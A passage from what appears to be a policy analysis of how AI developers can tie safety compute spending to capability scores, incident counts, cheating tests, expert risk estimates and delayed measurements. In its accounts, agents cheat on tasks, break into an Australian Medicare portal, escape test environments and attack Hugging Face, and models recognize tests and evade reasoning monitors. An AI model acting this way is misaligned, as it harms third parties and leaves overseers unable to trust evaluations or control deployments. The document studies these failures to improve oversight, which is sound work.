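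Changes in how hard a developer looks for misbehavior are more difficult to correct for. Suppose agents misbehave 50 times in a quarter and monitoring catches 20 percent of the cases, so the developer records 10. It then improves both its models and its monitoring. The next quarter, agents misbehave 25 times, monitoring catches 60 percent, and the developer records 15. Recorded cases have risen 50 percent while actual cases have fallen by half. Better detection may also explain why disclosures of software vulnerabilities jumped after Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) treats the jump as a sign that AI is finding flaws at scale, and most of those flaws were presumably there already.

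OpenAI's list has the same problem, since it includes only cases that the company found and chose to publish. Most of them date from just before the July break-in, which might mean that OpenAI's agents behaved worse then, or that the company searched those months most carefully.

A developer can estimate how many incidents it misses by staging some. If its monitors catch 12 of 20 staged break-ins, they probably catch about 60 percent of real ones, so 15 recorded incidents suggest about 25 in total. Canale recommends this calibration but warns that staged failures may be easier to find than natural ones, in which case the true total is higher than the estimate. Without such a correction, a developer that ties its safety budget to the incident count has an incentive to monitor less, because recording fewer incidents lowers the budget.

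### Test results

Tests solve the exposure problem because the tester decides how many times to run each model. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent. Gemini 3.8 Flash, also from Google, had the highest rate, 62.8 percent. The rates of the two Google models differ by a factor of nearly eight, so a model's cheating rate is a poor guide to how much its developer spends on safety.

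Whether the small differences mean anything depends on the number of runs. In 1,000 runs per model, 0.8 percent and 4.1 percent would be 8 cheats and 41, and luck would be very unlikely to explain that gap. In around 120 runs they would be about 1 and 5, and luck alone would produce a gap that large in the same direction 11 percent of the time. Repeating a scenario also adds less information than writing a new one. If a model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, then 25 scenarios are only 25 trials however often the tester repeats them, and even a perfect score would be consistent with a cheating rate of about 11 percent.

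The same caution applies to a test that OpenAI built after the July break-in. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards and GPT-6 Astra 0 percent. That is a large improvement for any plausible number of runs, but if there were 100, Astra's true rate could still be 3 percent, and a developer may run its agents millions of times.

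A zero could also mean that the model has learned to recognize tests. According to OpenAI's system card, which reports its safety tests, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Canale cites earlier research in which models get better at telling tests from real use as they grow, so this problem will probably get worse.

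Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of real tasks but never in tests it recognizes. If it recognizes half of its tests, its measured rate of misbehavior will be 1 percent. If the next version recognizes 90 percent, the measured rate will fall to 0.2 percent, although the model is no safer in use. METR raised this possibility after evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's obvious cheating somewhat reassuring, because more serious problems would probably be visible too, and warned that it might worry more about a future model that looked much cleaner.

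Testers can make it harder for a model to recognize a test by reusing real tasks. They can also measure the effect of recognition by varying how much a situation looks like a test and reporting how the model's behavior changes. Neither method is complete, because testers can't be sure which cues a model uses.

Tests of ability are less distorted when a model recognizes that it is being tested. The model can hide a skill, but it can't demonstrate one it lacks unless it cheats without the testers noticing. A test that shows a model breaking into a well-defended system is therefore strong evidence of danger, while a failed attempt is weak evidence of safety. OpenAI's August result on Astra's hacking ability was strong evidence of danger, and so a good reason to extend monitoring at once.

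### Experts' risk estimates

Experts can estimate the hazard directly, whereas capability scores, incidents and tests are stand-ins for it. Under a proposal from the AI Futures Project, several outside organizations would get the same access as employees, and each would estimate a company's risk over a coming period. A weighted average of their estimates would give the overall figure. These estimates would cover future risk and could account for factors no index includes, such as whether anyone has the authority to shut down a misbehaving model.

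Its main weakness is noise. Suppose three assessors put a developer's hazard at 0.2, 1 and 5 percent a month. The ordinary average is about 2.1 percent, but the geometric mean, which gives equal weight to proportional differences, is 1 percent. If the limit were 1.5 percent, the regulator's choice of average would decide whether the developer passed.

Experts can also make the same mistake together. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected the acceleration it found at Anthropic, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Better access corrected the mistake within months because capability growth can be measured, but no comparable measurement exists to correct a mistaken estimate of catastrophic risk. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies will press assessors for low estimates. Companies also control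 much of what outsiders see. Anthropic, for example, redacted METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration.

### Which signal suits which decision

A safety budget is the result of several decisions, and the signals suit some better than others.

| Decision | Most useful signal |
|---|---|
| How much monitoring to run | Hours of agent work, by capability of the model, and the share no monitor covers |
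| Whether to add a safeguard or stop a model now | A positive test for a dangerous ability, or one severe incident |
| Which problems safety staff should work on | Incidents, blocked attempts and cheating rates |
| How much compute to give safety research | Capability trend over six months or more, with experts' estimates of the exchange rate |
| Whether spending can safely fall | The share of planted failures that safeguards catch |

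Hours of agent work are the easiest of these to use, because the developer records them as they happen and monitoring costs rise in step with them. It is also hard to lower the count without running fewer agents. Hours don't measure how dangerous the work is, so the developer still needs ability tests to decide which models require the most expensive monitoring.

A single observation can be enough for an urgent decision. An agent that disables its own monitoring has shown that it can and will do so, and it would make no sense to wait for a statistically significant number of repeats. A false alarm wastes a few days or weeks of work, but the harm from missing a real problem might be irreversible. Records of ordinary incidents are more useful for their details, such as which safeguards failed and which kinds of task bring out bad behavior, than for the total count.

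The research budget is the hardest to set because research takes time to produce results, so it needs the earliest signals. Capability is the only measured signal that moves early enough, and how much a rise in capability should change the budget is still a matter of judgment. The best a developer can do today is track the capability of its own unreleased models, average out the noise and ask several well-informed people what the trend implies. Measuring Canale's exponents on larger models, especially for failures nobody knows to look for, would improve that judgment more than a more precise capability index.

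Cutting the budget requires stronger evidence than raising it. A drop in incidents or detected cheating can result from luck, less searching or a model that recognizes tests. Refusing to cut the budget on that basis also removes one incentive to search less. Tests with planted failures provide better evidence because the developer knows how many there were to find, but they cover only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to plant.

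## What do delays in measurement do to a spending rule?

An accurate signal can still mislead a developer if it arrives late, because the models keep improving in the meantime. The total delay also includes the time the developer takes to decide what to do and the time before its spending protects anyone.

### From a new danger to working protection

Nobody can measure an ability until someone has built a test for it. METR's software tasks stopped giving precise results in February 2026, and the version with longer tasks did not appear until November 20. For the nine months in between, METR's best-known measure gave only rough estimates of what the strongest models could do.

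Testers then have to find the prompts and tools that draw out everything a model can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions to people who asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release. Short deadlines make such gaps more likely. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) notes that METR tested OpenAI's o1 model with far fewer resources than its own example protocol called for, and that METR expected the scores to be too low.

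Incidents outside tests can go unnoticed for weeks. In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, Australia. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that this was one of many research questions that OpenAI uses in training and evaluation. The agent had difficulty finding the figure, so it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent read patient records. The dates in the table come from *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on emails that a minister released to parliament.

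| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI records the breach | June 19 to August 12 at the latest | up to 54 |
| OpenAI tells Services Australia, which runs Medicare | August 12 to September 10 | 29 |
| Services Australia confirms the flaw | September 10 to September 15 | 5 |
| The Prime Minister's office learns of it | September 15 to September 19 | 4 |

OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face break-in in July led it to review billions of earlier runs. Without that incident, the first delay might have been much longer. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said it spent the next four weeks "validating and investigating the facts". It then emailed an address for public tip-offs, where nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologizes for both the breach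 and the response.

Because disclosure was slow, Services Australia ran a portal with an open flaw for almost three months, and other developers could not check whether their own agents behaved the same way. The delay did not hold back OpenAI's own safety budget, because the company knew about the breach by August.

A prompt warning doesn't help if nobody acts on it. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that one of OpenAI's teams had noticed agents reaching the internet by May 26, before the Hugging Face break-in. The full investigation began only after July 19, so nearly all of that 54-day delay came from deciding to act. The Medicare breach happened during the same weeks, but it came from a different kind of exercise, and a faster response might not have prevented it. Bova and colleagues warn that staff with a deadline tend to dismiss early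 warnings as false alarms.

The last delay is the lead time before spending takes effect. A developer can extend an existing monitor to more of its models fairly quickly, but in Gan's scenario, safety research at the usual share takes about eight months to halve the hazard. A research budget that responds to an incident like the Medicare breach would therefore have its main effect about a year later.

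### How testing falls behind

Bova and colleagues model how far a set of tests lags behind the AI systems it covers. They rank all dangers on one scale of severity, $y$, and assume that the true danger of the leading systems, $y_t$, rises over time. They also assume that tests can miss dangers but never give false positives. The sensitivity $r(y)$ is the rate at which tests at severity $y$ detect a danger that is present. The developer's estimate, $\hat y$, is the most severe danger that any test has detected, so it can never exceed $y_t$.

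For the estimate to stay at or below some level, every test between that level and the true danger has to miss. The probability of that is

$$F(\hat y) = \exp\left(-\int_{\hat y}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right).$$

If the sensitivity is a constant $k$, the estimate soon settles at an average of $1/k$ below the true value, so quadrupling the sensitivity cuts the average shortfall to a quarter.

In the paper's examples, danger rises from 0 to 10 by one unit per time step, and the developer wants to know when it passes 5. The sensitivities in the table reproduce the paper's results.

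| Sensitivity of the tests | Average lag, when tests detect the crossing | Chance of missing it altogether |
|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 0.5 steps | almost none |
| 0.5 throughout | 1.5 steps | 8% |
| 2 up to severity 6, then 0.1 | just under 0.5 steps | 9% |
| 0.5 up to severity 6, then 0.1 | 1.3 steps | 41% |

Comparing the second and last rows shows that when the developer stops building tests for severe dangers, the chance of a miss rises fivefold but the average lag gets shorter. The average covers only the crossings that tests detected, and with few tests above severity 6, most of those are early detections. A developer that judges its tests by how quickly they detected past dangers could therefore think the tests were improving when they were getting worse.

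Competition widens the gap in two ways. As the rewards for releasing first grow, a company has a reason to spend less on new tests, and it has less time to build and run them when it expects rivals to release soon. In the simulation, generous early funding makes the estimate more accurate for a while. Then the models advance beyond the last well-funded tests, and a large gap opens just past the danger threshold, after a period when everyone had reason to trust the tests. Bova and colleagues assume that funding falls, based on models of technology races, so the simulation illustrates the result of underfunding but doesn't show that competition causes underfunding.

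One recommendation is to divide a fixed testing budget between dangers slightly beyond those of current models and much more severe ones. If all the money goes to the nearest dangers, the developer chooses each round of tests based on the last underestimate, and the errors build up. If it all goes to a distant threshold, nobody sees the trend leading up to it, and the lack of warning signs may encourage faster development. Starting late also costs more, because the developer has less time to make its tests equally sensitive and knows less about what to test for.

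The model doesn't fit real testing neatly, because tests produce false alarms and a combination of moderate dangers can be worse than any of them alone. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another testing organization, and concluded that it was too hard to infer the tests' sensitivities from them. The model explains how lags arise, but a developer can't use it to work out how long its own lag is.

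### How much time a detected trend leaves

Later work examines what a developer can still do after detecting something. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models AI research as a series of improvements that arrive at random times, and increasingly often as AI systems help with the research. If this feedback is strong enough, capability in the model reaches infinity on a finite date. That date marks where the model breaks down and is not a forecast, but it gives a way to count the time remaining.

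They ask how soon an observer could tell accelerating progress from steady progress in the best case, where the observer sees every improvement and knows both the starting rate and exactly how fast progress would accelerate. Suppose each improvement doubles capability, the first takes 4.5 months on average, and the expected time to the breakdown is 19 months. By their formulas, the observer needs nine improvements to keep the chance of error below 5 percent, and by then the expected time left is about 1.7 months. The warning comes much earlier if progress comes in smaller steps. If each improvement adds only 1 percent, the observer needs about 130 of them, but roughly 60 percent of the time remains.

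A real observer knows less and would need more data. Li and colleagues suggest the observer would need about 1.6 times as many improvements if the starting rate is unknown, though they have not proved this.

The paper also calculates that, to have a 95 percent chance of completing a 12-month response in time, a developer has to start while capability still takes at least 5.6 months to double. In the example above, the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, so it is already too late for that level of confidence. The growth rates are published central estimates used only as illustrations. A response with a long lead time has to start before the evidence for it is conclusive, and this conclusion doesn't depend on those rates.

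### When spending follows a late measure

Suppose a developer sets its safety compute in proportion to a capability measure that doubles every six months. If its latest reading is three months old, capability has since grown by a factor of $2^{3/6}$, or 1.41, and safety compute is 29 percent lower than it would be with a current reading. If the reading is six months old, safety compute is 50 percent too low. The shortfall persists because the developer is always using an old reading.

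A shortfall in safety spending may reduce protection by a smaller percentage. Under Gan's formula for safety learning, cutting the safety share by 29 percent from its usual 5 percent slows learning by only about 8 percent, and halving it slows learning by about 15 percent. Monitoring coverage, however, falls in proportion to spending, so a developer that buys 29 percent too little monitoring leaves 29 percent of its agents' work unwatched.

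The developer can correct an old reading by multiplying it by the growth it expects since then. If the true growth rate is $a$ and the developer assumes $\hat a$, spending is $e^{(\hat a - a)L}$ times the right amount, where $L$ is the delay in months. The spending error from a wrong growth rate therefore grows with the delay. The table gives this error when the measure actually doubles every six months.

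| Delay | No correction | Developer assumes it doubles every 9 months | Developer assumes it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 29% too low | 11% too low | 19% too high |
| 6 months | 50% too low | 21% too low | 41% too high |
| 12 months | 75% too low | 37% too low | 100% too high |

Errors of this size are realistic. If METR's central estimate of the speedup at Anthropic meant a doubling every six months, its range would imply a doubling every four to nine months, approximately.

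Forecasting also amplifies noise in individual readings. A developer might work out the growth rate from its last two readings, taken three months apart, and use it to forecast six months ahead. If the latest reading is 5 percent too high, the forecast will be about 16 percent too high, because the error inflates both the starting point and the growth rate.

### When spending corrects a gap it sees late

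A developer could instead estimate how far its safety work falls short of what it needs, and close part of that gap each month. Let $x$ be the gap, $g$ the amount by which the need grows each month (the drift), and $k$ the fraction of the visible gap that the developer closes each month. If it sees the gap $L$ months late, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = g - k\,x(t-L).$$

The gap settles at $g/k$, where the two terms balance. It never closes, because the need keeps rising and this rule raises spending only in response to a measured gap. A larger $k$ leaves a smaller lasting gap, which seems to favor a strong response.

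The delay limits how strongly the rule can respond. If $z$ is the distance between the gap and its resting value, then $dz/dt = -k\,z(t-L)$. A smooth approach has the form $e^{-rt}$, which solves this equation only if $k = re^{-rL}$. The right side is largest when $r = 1/L$, where it equals $1/(eL)$. If $kL$ is more than $1/e$, about 0.37, no smooth approach exists, and the gap swings around its resting value. The swings die out if $kL$ is below $\pi/2$, about 1.57, and grow if it is above.

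With a six-month delay, the developer has to keep $k$ below about 0.06 a month to avoid overshooting. The table shows what happens at three strengths of response if the developer starts with no gap.

| Fraction of visible gap closed each month | Resting value, in months of drift | Path of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.061 | 16 | Rises smoothly to the resting value |
| 0.2 | 5 | Peaks at 8.5, falls to 2.7, then settles |
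| 0.3 | 3.3 | Peaks at 7.7, falls below zero, peaks at 9.7, then swings ever more widely |

If the need for safety work doubles every six months, sixteen months of drift leaves a developer 2.7 doublings behind, supplying only about 15 percent of the work it needs.

The middle row shows what causes the swings. The gap peaks in month 11, but the developer doesn't see the peak until month 17. It raises spending fastest then, although the real gap has already fallen to 5.7 months of drift. By month 24 the gap is down to 2.7, about half its resting value.

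When measurements arrive late, a developer must choose between correcting slowly and letting its spending swing, because the gap it sees does not yet reflect its recent spending. If it responds to that gap in full each month, it corrects the same shortfall several times over. If it responds gently enough to avoid this, its spending falls far behind the need. Swings disrupt a safety program because a developer can move chips back and forth but can't easily dismiss researchers and rehire them a year later.

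### What each remedy costs

A developer can act on forecasts and use the late signal only to correct them. In the second example, a forecast that captured 80 percent of the drift would cut the standing gap from 16 months to about 3. The developer can also subtract the expected effect of money it spent during the delay from the measured gap, to avoid correcting the same gap twice. But this subtraction is only as accurate as the developer's estimate of how effective safety spending is.

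The forecasts are weak. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes this to unreliable benchmarks and scarce data on how quickly training methods improve. It says that if this improvement continues at the upper end of current estimates, models could reach the same capability in 2030 with 10 to 100 times less compute, a very wide range. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability is much worse than building tests too early. In the first example, a developer with a six-month delay that planned for doubling every four months would spend 41 percent too much, or about 2 extra percentage points of its compute if its safety share were 5 percent. That excess is small enough to accept for monitoring and testing, but the argument is weaker for research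 programs that would take a third of a developer's compute.

A developer could also hold a reserve of chips to switch to safety as soon as a warning arrives. In the first example, the reserve would have to equal 41 percent of current safety compute to cover a three-month delay, and 100 percent to cover six months. A developer with no idle chips would have to take the reserve from customers or capability research, but it could use those chips for interruptible work until a warning arrived. OpenAI in effect improvised a reserve when it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. A reserve helps most with monitoring, where more chips immediately give more coverage. It helps less with research, because in Gan's scenario halving the hazard takes 2.9 months even with every chip on safety research.

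Shortening the delay is more reliable than forecasting because it works whatever the growth rate. Without overshoot, the smallest standing gap is $e$ times the delay, so each month cut from the delay removes about 2.7 months of drift. In the Medicare case, the longest delay was in noticing the breach, and the remedy was to monitor runs as they happened. OpenAI has since expanded this monitoring, which adds about 20 percent to the compute of the work it covers.

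Governments can shorten disclosure delays by making reporting mandatory. On November 10, 2026, Australia announced that it would require companies to report AI-related security incidents and cases where AI systems don't behave as intended, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. A new regulator will be able to impose large fines. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting, and acknowledged that reporting is now voluntary. Quick reports would contain more mistakes, and checking them takes time. Services Australia took five days to confirm a report that was correct. The government also doesn't plan to introduce the bill until 2027.

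Finally, a developer can slow capability to let measurement catch up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls it "control lag" when important changes to deployed systems come faster than people can assess and respond to them, and notes that postponing deployment can close the gap. If the measure in the first example doubled every 12 months instead of every six, a six-month delay would leave spending 29 percent too low instead of 50 percent. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research is a small step in this direction. Li and colleagues find that any fixed delay before improvements feed back into research prevents growth from running away to infinity in their model, but growth can still be fast. With a three-month delay, a tenfold gain in capability would become a hundredfold gain about six months later and a ten-thousandfold gain six months after that.

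Slowing down reduces the developer's revenue and its lead, though by less than the length of the pause suggests. By the formulas in Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start postpones the end by only 5.2 months, because the developer's compute keeps growing and it resumes with four times as many chips. Gan finds that if a rival keeps racing, a monthly risk ceiling and a delay before new models join research both lower the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the global chance, because they slow the leader late in development, when the rival can catch up at a high level of capability.

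## Which spending rules have been proposed, and how does each behave?

A spending rule ties a developer's choices to something the developer or an outsider can observe. Some rules set the safety share directly. Others limit capability research or hold back a new model, which frees chips or time that the developer may or may not use for safety.

| Rule | Trigger | Response | What someone has to observe | How it usually fails |
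|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floor or cap | None, it always applies | Keep safety above a minimum share, or capability research below a maximum | How the developer uses its chips | The developer relabels capability work |
| Share tied to capability | A rise in a capability score | Raise the safety share | Scores of unreleased models | The share rises too late, or the score is wrong |
| Threshold | A model reaches a set ability | Add safeguards before going further | The ability, and whether the safeguards work | The tests give no clear answer |
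| Waiting period | A stronger model finishes training | Keep it out of capability research for a time | What work the model does | The wait is too short to matter |
| Incident response | A recorded failure | Move chips and staff to safety | Failures | Most of the spending follows the harm |
| Risk ceiling | Assessors put the hazard above a limit | Slow down or add protection | The hazard itself | The assessors are wrong or under pressure |

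### Floors and caps on compute

In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. In Gan's full-speed allocation, safety and capability research together use only 55 percent of compute, so giving safety a third of that would raise its share of all compute from 5 to about 18 percent.

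In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed two floors for the US government to enforce. Companies would use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, or donate the latter to safety nonprofits. That would leave at most 5 percent for capability research, down from 50 percent in Gan's scenario. Under Gan's square-root rule, capability research would then run at about 32 percent of full speed. The group assumes a capability spillover equal to another 5 percent of compute, which would raise that to about 45 percent. The same spillover would speed up capability research by only about 5 percent at today's allocation, so it matters much more once a floor binds.

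A company could get around the customer floor by having an outside firm generate training data with the company's models and then buying the data. To prevent this, the group would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on what their customers produce. The safety floor has a bigger loophole because a company can label capability research as safety research, and the group thinks a regulator would find the two very hard to tell apart. The group would therefore have auditors check that the company publishes its results and nearly all the code. A company that did capability research under the safety label would then pay for the chips and share the benefit with every rival.

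Publication could also make the safety research worse, since a company won't test safeguards on its newest methods if that means revealing them. The group would start the floor at 5 percent, which is low enough to accept even if companies spent all the money on capabilities. It would raise the floor toward 25 percent once the arrangement was producing useful safety work.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap on the share of compute that goes to capability research, instead of a floor, and lets each company choose among the other uses. In its illustration, a 20 percent cap cuts capability research from 66 percent of compute and raises other research from 4 to 11 percent. Customer service rises from 19 to 51 percent, which takes up about 32 of the 46 points that the cap frees. The cap therefore strongly limits the speed of capability research but only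 weakly guarantees safety spending.

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by a year. Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. Going from 66 to 15 percent cuts the research budget 4.4-fold, and a budget that doubles every six months takes about 13 months to grow back.

That arithmetic also shows why a constant cap slows progress only temporarily. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), the length of the tasks that AI can complete grows at a rate proportional to compute growth, so halving one rate halves the other. A constant cap cuts research compute once and then lets it grow as fast as before, so a lasting slowdown would need a cap that keeps tightening. The model leaves out the possibility that AI improves itself mainly through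 better software, in which case progress could accelerate even under a cap.

To enforce the cap, each company would log the hours and purpose of every job its chips run, and an independent auditor would check the totals. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, concede that the basic method would fail against a company trying hard to evade it. They think extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company under a 15 percent cap could use 21 percent for capability research and run it about 18 percent faster than it could at 15 percent.

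*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* combines a hard cap on research compute with a tax that rises as a company approaches the cap. The cap is for dangers that could arise suddenly, such as a model that pursues its own goals. The tax is for harms that grow smoothly with capability, such as changes that society needs time to adapt to. This division matches Weitzman's rule for when to fix an amount and when to set a price.

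### Shares that rise with capability

A spending floor stays the same whether models are weak or strong, so the AI Futures Project would adjust its floors as capability rises, using a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. It has not published a formula, and the choice of one matters a great deal.

Suppose the safety share rises in step with capability, from 5 percent at the start of Gan's scenario to 25 percent at the end. The share is only 9 percent after nine months and 15 percent after fifteen months, because half of the rise in capability happens in the last three months. Most of the extra research would come too late to protect against most of the danger. A developer could avoid this by tying the share to the capability it expects in a year, but it would then rely on forecasts, which are weak.

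### Thresholds

A threshold rule takes effect only when a model reaches a stated ability. The Institute for Progress proposes thresholds for AI systems that do AI research. If a company passes one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to serving customers or making further automation safer. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version by Fist, Khan and colleagues, adds that any such rule should impose little burden if automated research turns out to be harmless. A threshold meets that condition more easily than a floor, which takes resources away from customers or researchers from the first day.

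Amodei wants a stricter version, in which regulators could block the training or release of a model that reaches a set capability without safety and security to match. This is the last of his five principles for legislation, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic is applying a similar condition to itself and will delay pretraining again if it judges in January that its security and alignment work has not improved enough.

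Gan's formulas allow a rough estimate of what a threshold can achieve. Suppose the developer stops capability research at the halfway mark, about month 15, until safety research has halved the hazard. The pause lasts about 3.7 months if all the capability research chips move to safety. A quarter of the cumulative hazard comes before the pause, and the pause halves the rest, so the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 58 percent, not counting the danger of running the halfway model during the pause. Customers lose no chips but wait longer for better models.

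The example assumes that the developer can tell when it has halved the hazard, but a real test may be inconclusive. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that researchers testing OpenAI's Astra found that it could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The researchers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A threshold rule therefore has to specify what happens after an unclear result. If the developer may proceed unless a test finds danger, a dangerous model that recognizes tests may pass. If the developer has to demonstrate safety first, it may have to stop for a long time.

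### Waiting periods

A waiting period keeps each new model out of capability research for a fixed time after training. The AI Futures Project suggested in August that companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait.

The rule slows a company more when AI is speeding up research more. Someone who doubts that AI will soon improve itself quickly can accept it, because they would expect it to slow the company only a little. The rule also delays when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. The public may get a model before the company's own researchers can use it for capability work. Auditors have to judge which work counts as capability research, and the company has a reason to label such work as something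 else.

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time the waits would add. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median results for two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
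| 60 to 90-day wait from January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

The second delay is longer than the wait itself because the wait recurs. Each better model starts helping with research later, so the next one arrives later too, and the delays add up. Lifland calls the assumptions for the longer wait generous, since they apply it to every small model improvement, not only to major releases. The ranges around these medians are wide.

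By the same modeling, Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The figure is small because the company's other research continues, and much of the next model's improvement comes from that research.

These delays reduce risk only if the developer learns something useful in the added time. In Gan's scenario, which ends at about the second milestone, a five-month delay would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 59 percent if it came before any of the hazard and added no danger of its own. Under the same conditions, a four-week delay would lower it to about 72 percent, and a three-day delay would lower it by less than half a percentage point. Real delays would reduce the risk less, because they spread the added time over the whole period, including the dangerous part.

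In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI called the proposed waits "too fast" and said nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Outsiders also can't easily check a voluntary wait. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic exempts safety work and decides for itself which work is exempt.

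### Responses to incidents

Software companies already use a rule that responds to failures, called an error budget, which Google's reliability engineers popularized. A team sets a target, such as answering 99.9 percent of requests correctly, and the remaining 0.1 percent is its budget. A service with 10 million requests a month can fail 10,000 of them. The team keeps releasing features while some of the budget is left. When it runs out, the team stops releasing, because new releases cause many of the failures, and works on reliability until the service is back within its target.

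The rule works because failures are frequent and minor. If a bad release doubles the failure rate to 0.2 percent, the service fails about 20,000 times in a month instead of 10,000. The team uses up its budget by the middle of the month, and the increase is too large to be due to chance. Each failure delays a customer by a few seconds, so the team can learn from thousands of them without doing much harm.

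Suppose a developer gives itself a budget of a 1 percent chance of catastrophe a month. It would have no failures to count until a catastrophe happened, and by then it would be too late to correct its spending. Even a developer five times over its budget would have a 54 percent chance of going a year without a catastrophe.

A developer can set a budget for lesser failures that tend to come before a catastrophe, such as an agent trying to get around its controls. These attempts are common enough to count. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in the July 2026 incident, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems, and the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board. A budget of, say, one escape per million hours of agent work would have stopped the tests after the first few escapes,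 but only if OpenAI had been monitoring the tests, which it was not.

A rule that raises safety spending after an incident also needs a condition for ending the increase, or the extra effort may fade without anyone deciding to end it. NASA reorganized its safety oversight after the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. When Columbia was lost in 2003, the investigating board concluded that the organizational failures behind the first accident were still there. One agency's history can't provide precise guidance on spending, but it suggests that a developer should decide in advance how long a larger safety share will last and what evidence would justify cutting it.

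### One scenario under several rules

Suppose a developer's compute doubles every six months for 18 months, and one unit is all the compute it has in the first month, before any growth. If the developer devotes 5 percent of its compute to safety, it uses about 3 units for safety over the whole period. At 25 percent, it uses about 15. If it starts at 5 percent and moves to 25 percent after an incident at month 12, it uses about 10.

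By this count, the incident rule looks two thirds as good as a constant 25 percent, but 87 percent of its safety compute comes after the incident, when little time is left for the results to protect anyone. The table applies Gan's formulas to the same rules, taking the extra compute from customers so that the models arrive on the same dates. The last column keeps the full-speed chance at 75 percent and uses the variant of Gan's model in which safety research speeds up with total compute, which weakens the case for spending early.

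| Safety share | Safety compute, in units | Services customers lose | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if research speeds up with total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 3 | none | 75% | 75% |
| 5%, then 25% after an incident at month 12 | 10 | 15% | 68% | 58% |
| 5% rising to 25% in step with capability | 8 | 10% | 67% | 60% |
| 25.8% for the first year, then 5% | 8 | 11% | 52% | 43% |
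| 25% throughout | 15 | 25% | 46% | 32% |

The incident rule costs customers more than spending heavily in the first year does, and it leaves the chance of catastrophe about 16 percentage points higher. Tying the share to capability costs less but protects no better. Under both rules, spending comes late, when research protects least and customers value the chips most.

The outcome under the incident rule also depends on whether and when an incident happens to occur. The chance of catastrophe is about 72 percent if the incident comes at month 15 instead of month 12, and 75 percent if none comes. A developer with poor monitoring, or one whose models hide their misbehavior, would do worst under this rule.

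These results are based on constant safety productivity. A large rise in productivity near the end would narrow the gap between the late rules and the early one.

### Risk ceilings

A risk ceiling limits the hazard itself, whereas the rules above all respond to proxies for it. Outside assessors estimate the hazard, and the company has to keep it below the limit. The AI Futures Project used 1 percent a month as an example.

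The group started from an estimate that this kind of regulation could lower the chance of an AI takeover from 75 to around 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. A 40 percent chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 0.51. Split among three leading companies, that is about 0.17 each, or just under 1 percent a month over 18 months. The group would set the limit lower in the early months and higher in the later, more dangerous ones.

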